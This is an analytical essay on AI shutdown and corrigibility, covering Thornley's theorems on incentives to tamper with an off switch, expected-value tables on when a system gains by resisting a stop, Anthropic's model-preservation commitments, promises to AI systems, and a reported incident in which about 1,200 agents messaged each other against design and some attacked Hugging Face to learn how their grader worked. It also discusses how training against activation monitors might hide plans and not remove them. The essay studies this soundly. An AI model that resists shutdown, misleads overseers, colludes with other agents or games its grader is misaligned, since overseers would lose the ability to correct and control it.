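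Later work suggests that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all of the paper's criteria in every situation in a broad class that includes cases where the system can tamper with its own rewards. A shutdown also has to stop whatever the system has started. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats obeying an instruction and shutting down as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have also shut down.

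### Thornley's theorems

Thornley uses three theorems to argue that the features that make a system useful also tend to give it a reason to interfere with its off switch.

The first concerns a system that has a preference between running and shutting down. If it can change the chance that someone presses the button, it will. Suppose it values running at 10 and shutdown at 4, and expects people to press the button half the time. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, while interfering to cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent has an expected value of 9.4.

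The second shows why a useful system would seldom be neutral. Thornley considers a system that discovers facts and prefers finding more of them. It can find between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The system can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. If it doesn't mind whether it finds three facts in a short run or in a long one, it must prefer finding four in a long run to finding three in a short one, which gives it a reason to prolong the run.

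According to the third, patient systems will also make sacrifices to control the button. If a system would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 now, it would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown before the next period. Designers could make the system less patient, but then it would neglect work that takes time to produce results.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that the system can compare any two outcomes and that it has no dislike of tampering with the button in itself. Designers could try to train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. A system that had learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, mislead the people in charge or recruit another system to help. Its dislike might also hold during training but give way later, when it had more to gain from tampering.

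Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorems leave out what a system learns from a request to stop. A system might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because it cares what they want or because the request suggests danger. Similarly, a dog may want to eat something it found in the street and still drop it when its owner asks. Thorstad also expects training to carry over to new situations better than Thornley fears, so that a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another.

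Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show a real system would resist an urgent request in a catastrophe. But a developer that relies on an off switch needs to know that the system will not resist, and Thornley's doubts about testing for this remain. Thorstad's argument also gives officials a reason to explain their orders, because a system that takes a stop as evidence of danger learns more from a clear explanation than from a letter without reasons, such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

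Thornley and others have tried to get around the theorems by training systems that do not compare runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes simple agents that collect coins in a simulated grid. They choose at random between a short run and a long one, then collect as many coins as they can in that time. They have no reason to prevent a shutdown, but they also give up the benefits of running longer. If a short run earned one coin and a long run 100, such an agent would average 50.5 coins. Its designers acknowledge this drawback. Thornley (2025) presents the wider project as using decision theory for AI engineering.

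### Preserving retired models

Developers can also try to reduce what a model loses when it is stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of future models it used heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record the model's preferences about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

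Anthropic gave two reasons that concern the models themselves. Models that expect to be replaced may misbehave to avoid it, and they might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company called the second possibility the most speculative. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote an interview protocol and published a support page.

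Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users kept access to the model. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays after the model asked for a way to share its "musings". Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models running rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called the original commitments "excellent first steps" but wanted more practical ways to keep older models accessible.

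Preserving a model could reduce its reason to resist a stop. Suppose a system values continuing to run at 100 and permanent deletion at zero. Resisting takes effort worth 20 and works 30 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps the weights, the system has a 40 per cent chance of being run again, which it also values at 100.

| What the system believes | Value of accepting the stop | Value of resisting |
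|---|---|---|
| The developer will delete it | 0 | 10 |
| The developer will certainly keep it | 40 | 38 |
| There is a 50% chance that the developer will keep it | 20 | 24 |
| There is a 50% chance that the developer will keep it, but only if it does not resist | 20 | 10 |

The promise works here only if the system is at least 83 per cent sure that the developer will keep it. The promise also makes resistance less risky, because a system that resisted and failed would still be preserved. Making preservation conditional on good behaviour would reduce the confidence needed to 25 per cent. But a threat to delete a system that resisted would be hard to believe, since investigators would want to study it. A threat never to run it again outside the laboratory would be more believable.

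The example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the system cares about running again. If it cares only about finishing its current task, storing its weights will not help unless someone also lets it finish. That is harder to promise in an emergency, because the task may be what alarmed the developer.

### Retraining after an incident

After an incident, a developer can correct the existing model or retrain from an earlier version. Correcting the existing model saves work but may leave the fault in place. If developers penalise only the misconduct they catch, the model may learn to avoid only those acts, or to avoid getting caught. Retraining from an earlier version starts without the old model's habits, but may produce them again if the developer doesn't fix what caused them.

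Perez cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main aim seemed to be to find out how the program grading them worked. The cause of the attack matters because, if it was the pursuit of a high score, a new run with the same kind of scoring could produce the same behaviour.

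OpenAI responded by postponing its largest planned training run, which is different from discarding a trained model and starting again. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, but it is not clear from the new version number whether the company restarted training.

OpenAI also introduced monitoring that begins with classifiers inspecting a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or small piece of text. This could reveal a plan before the model acts on it. But if the developer then trained the model until the alarms stopped, the training might have removed either the plan or only the signs that the classifiers detect. Keeping some monitors out of training would help the developer tell which had happened.

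### Promises to AI systems

A developer could offer a model something in return for accepting a stop or admitting a fault, such as a promise to run it again later, act on its recorded preferences or set aside computing power for a project it chose. Anthropic says it is exploring ways to give past models "some concrete means of pursuing their interests", but it has not committed to any.

A model would have good reason to doubt such a promise. The developer controls what the model sees and remembers, and often tests models in fictional situations, so a real offer might look like another test. Once the model is off, it cannot check whether the developer has kept its word, and it has no legal standing to complain. The developer also has less reason to keep the promise after it has got what it wanted. The same problem weakens governments' pledges not to rescue firms. Anthropic acknowledges that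 a model's answers in retirement interviews may depend on whether it thinks the interview is real and how much it trusts the company.

A promise is easier to believe when it costs little to keep. Storing a model's weights costs little, so Anthropic has little to gain by breaking its commitment to store them, although that commitment would end if the company did. A promise to keep running every old model would be worth more to a model that wanted to continue, but it would be harder to believe, because it would cost far more and a company short of money would be tempted to stop.

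Developers could make larger promises more believable by giving an outside trustee a copy of the weights and the money to run them. The trustee would need strong security, since a stolen copy of a dangerous model could do serious harm. Developers could also publish what they promised each model and whether they kept those promises. Later models might learn of this record from their training data or by searching for it. Lying to models in tests could weaken the record's effect, so a developer might reserve specific wording for real offers and never use it in tests.

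Rewards could also teach models to resist, if a developer made concessions only to models that resisted and trained later models on the results. Offering the same terms to every model before any dispute would avoid this. Anthropic's interviews are close to this approach, because the company asks models for their preferences whether or not they have objected to retirement.
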